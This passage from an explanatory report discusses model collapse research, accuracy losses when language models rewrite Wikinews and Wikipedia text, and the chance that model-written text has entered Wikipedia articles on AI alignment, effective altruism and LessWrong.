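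Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't normally throw away their old data. When the researchers added each model generation's output to the human text, instead of replacing the human text with it, the models didn't collapse. This fits the toy model, in which human writing stops the encyclopedia from drifting without limit.

Neither experiment matches Wikipedia's situation exactly. Wikipedia's edit histories keep the human text, but a rewrite replaces the old wording in the current article, and corpora such as the one behind the Comma models include only the latest version. Developers who wanted to preserve older human accounts of effective altruism would have to include old revisions or use old web crawls.

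Loss of rare material could also affect framing even when a model's text remains coherent. For example, a model asked to shorten Wikipedia's LessWrong article might well drop the survey figure showing how few users were neoreactionaries and keep the more familiar association between the forum and neoreaction.

Huang and colleagues simulated a milder problem, in which one model rewrites a text once and another uses the result. They had models revise articles from Wikinews, Wikipedia's sister site for news, then asked chatbots more than 1,800 questions answerable from the originals. Accuracy changed little with revisions by GPT-4o-mini but fell clearly with those by Gemini 1.5 Flash. It fell less with revisions by the newer Gemini 3.

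One of the errors came from blurred attribution. In the original article, President Macron of France questioned how Ukraine was supposed to protect Kharkiv. The revision merged this into a sentence about statements from Macron and the UK, and a chatbot then answered "the U.K." instead of "France". A similar change could turn a description that Wikipedia attributes to effective altruism's proponents into a statement of fact.

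In another simulation, the researchers took Wikipedia sentences from a translation test, replaced the human reference translations with GPT-4o-mini's, and rescored several translation programs. Most scores rose, and two programs swapped places in the ranking for French. Model-written text in a reference work can therefore distort the tests researchers use to judge other models, as well as what those models learn.

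### Articles on AI safety and these movements

There seems to be no published evidence that a language model drafted any of Wikipedia's articles on AI alignment, effective altruism, LessWrong or the rationalist community. People did the main rewrites of the alignment article in 2021 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed. The banner questioning that article's style isn't evidence that a model helped write it.

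This doesn't rule out smaller contributions. All four articles have changed since 2022, and detectors are worst at spotting the short rewrites that an editor might make to a disputed paragraph. A researcher could run every substantial addition through Pangram, using those from before ChatGPT to measure false alarms. The researcher could then ask the editors who added the flagged passages how they wrote them.

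New articles on little-known AI safety organisations are more likely than these four to contain model-written text. Few editors watch them, and the organisations' supporters have a reason to write them, much like the people behind the promotional articles that Brooks and colleagues found. These new articles are also the most likely to influence a model.
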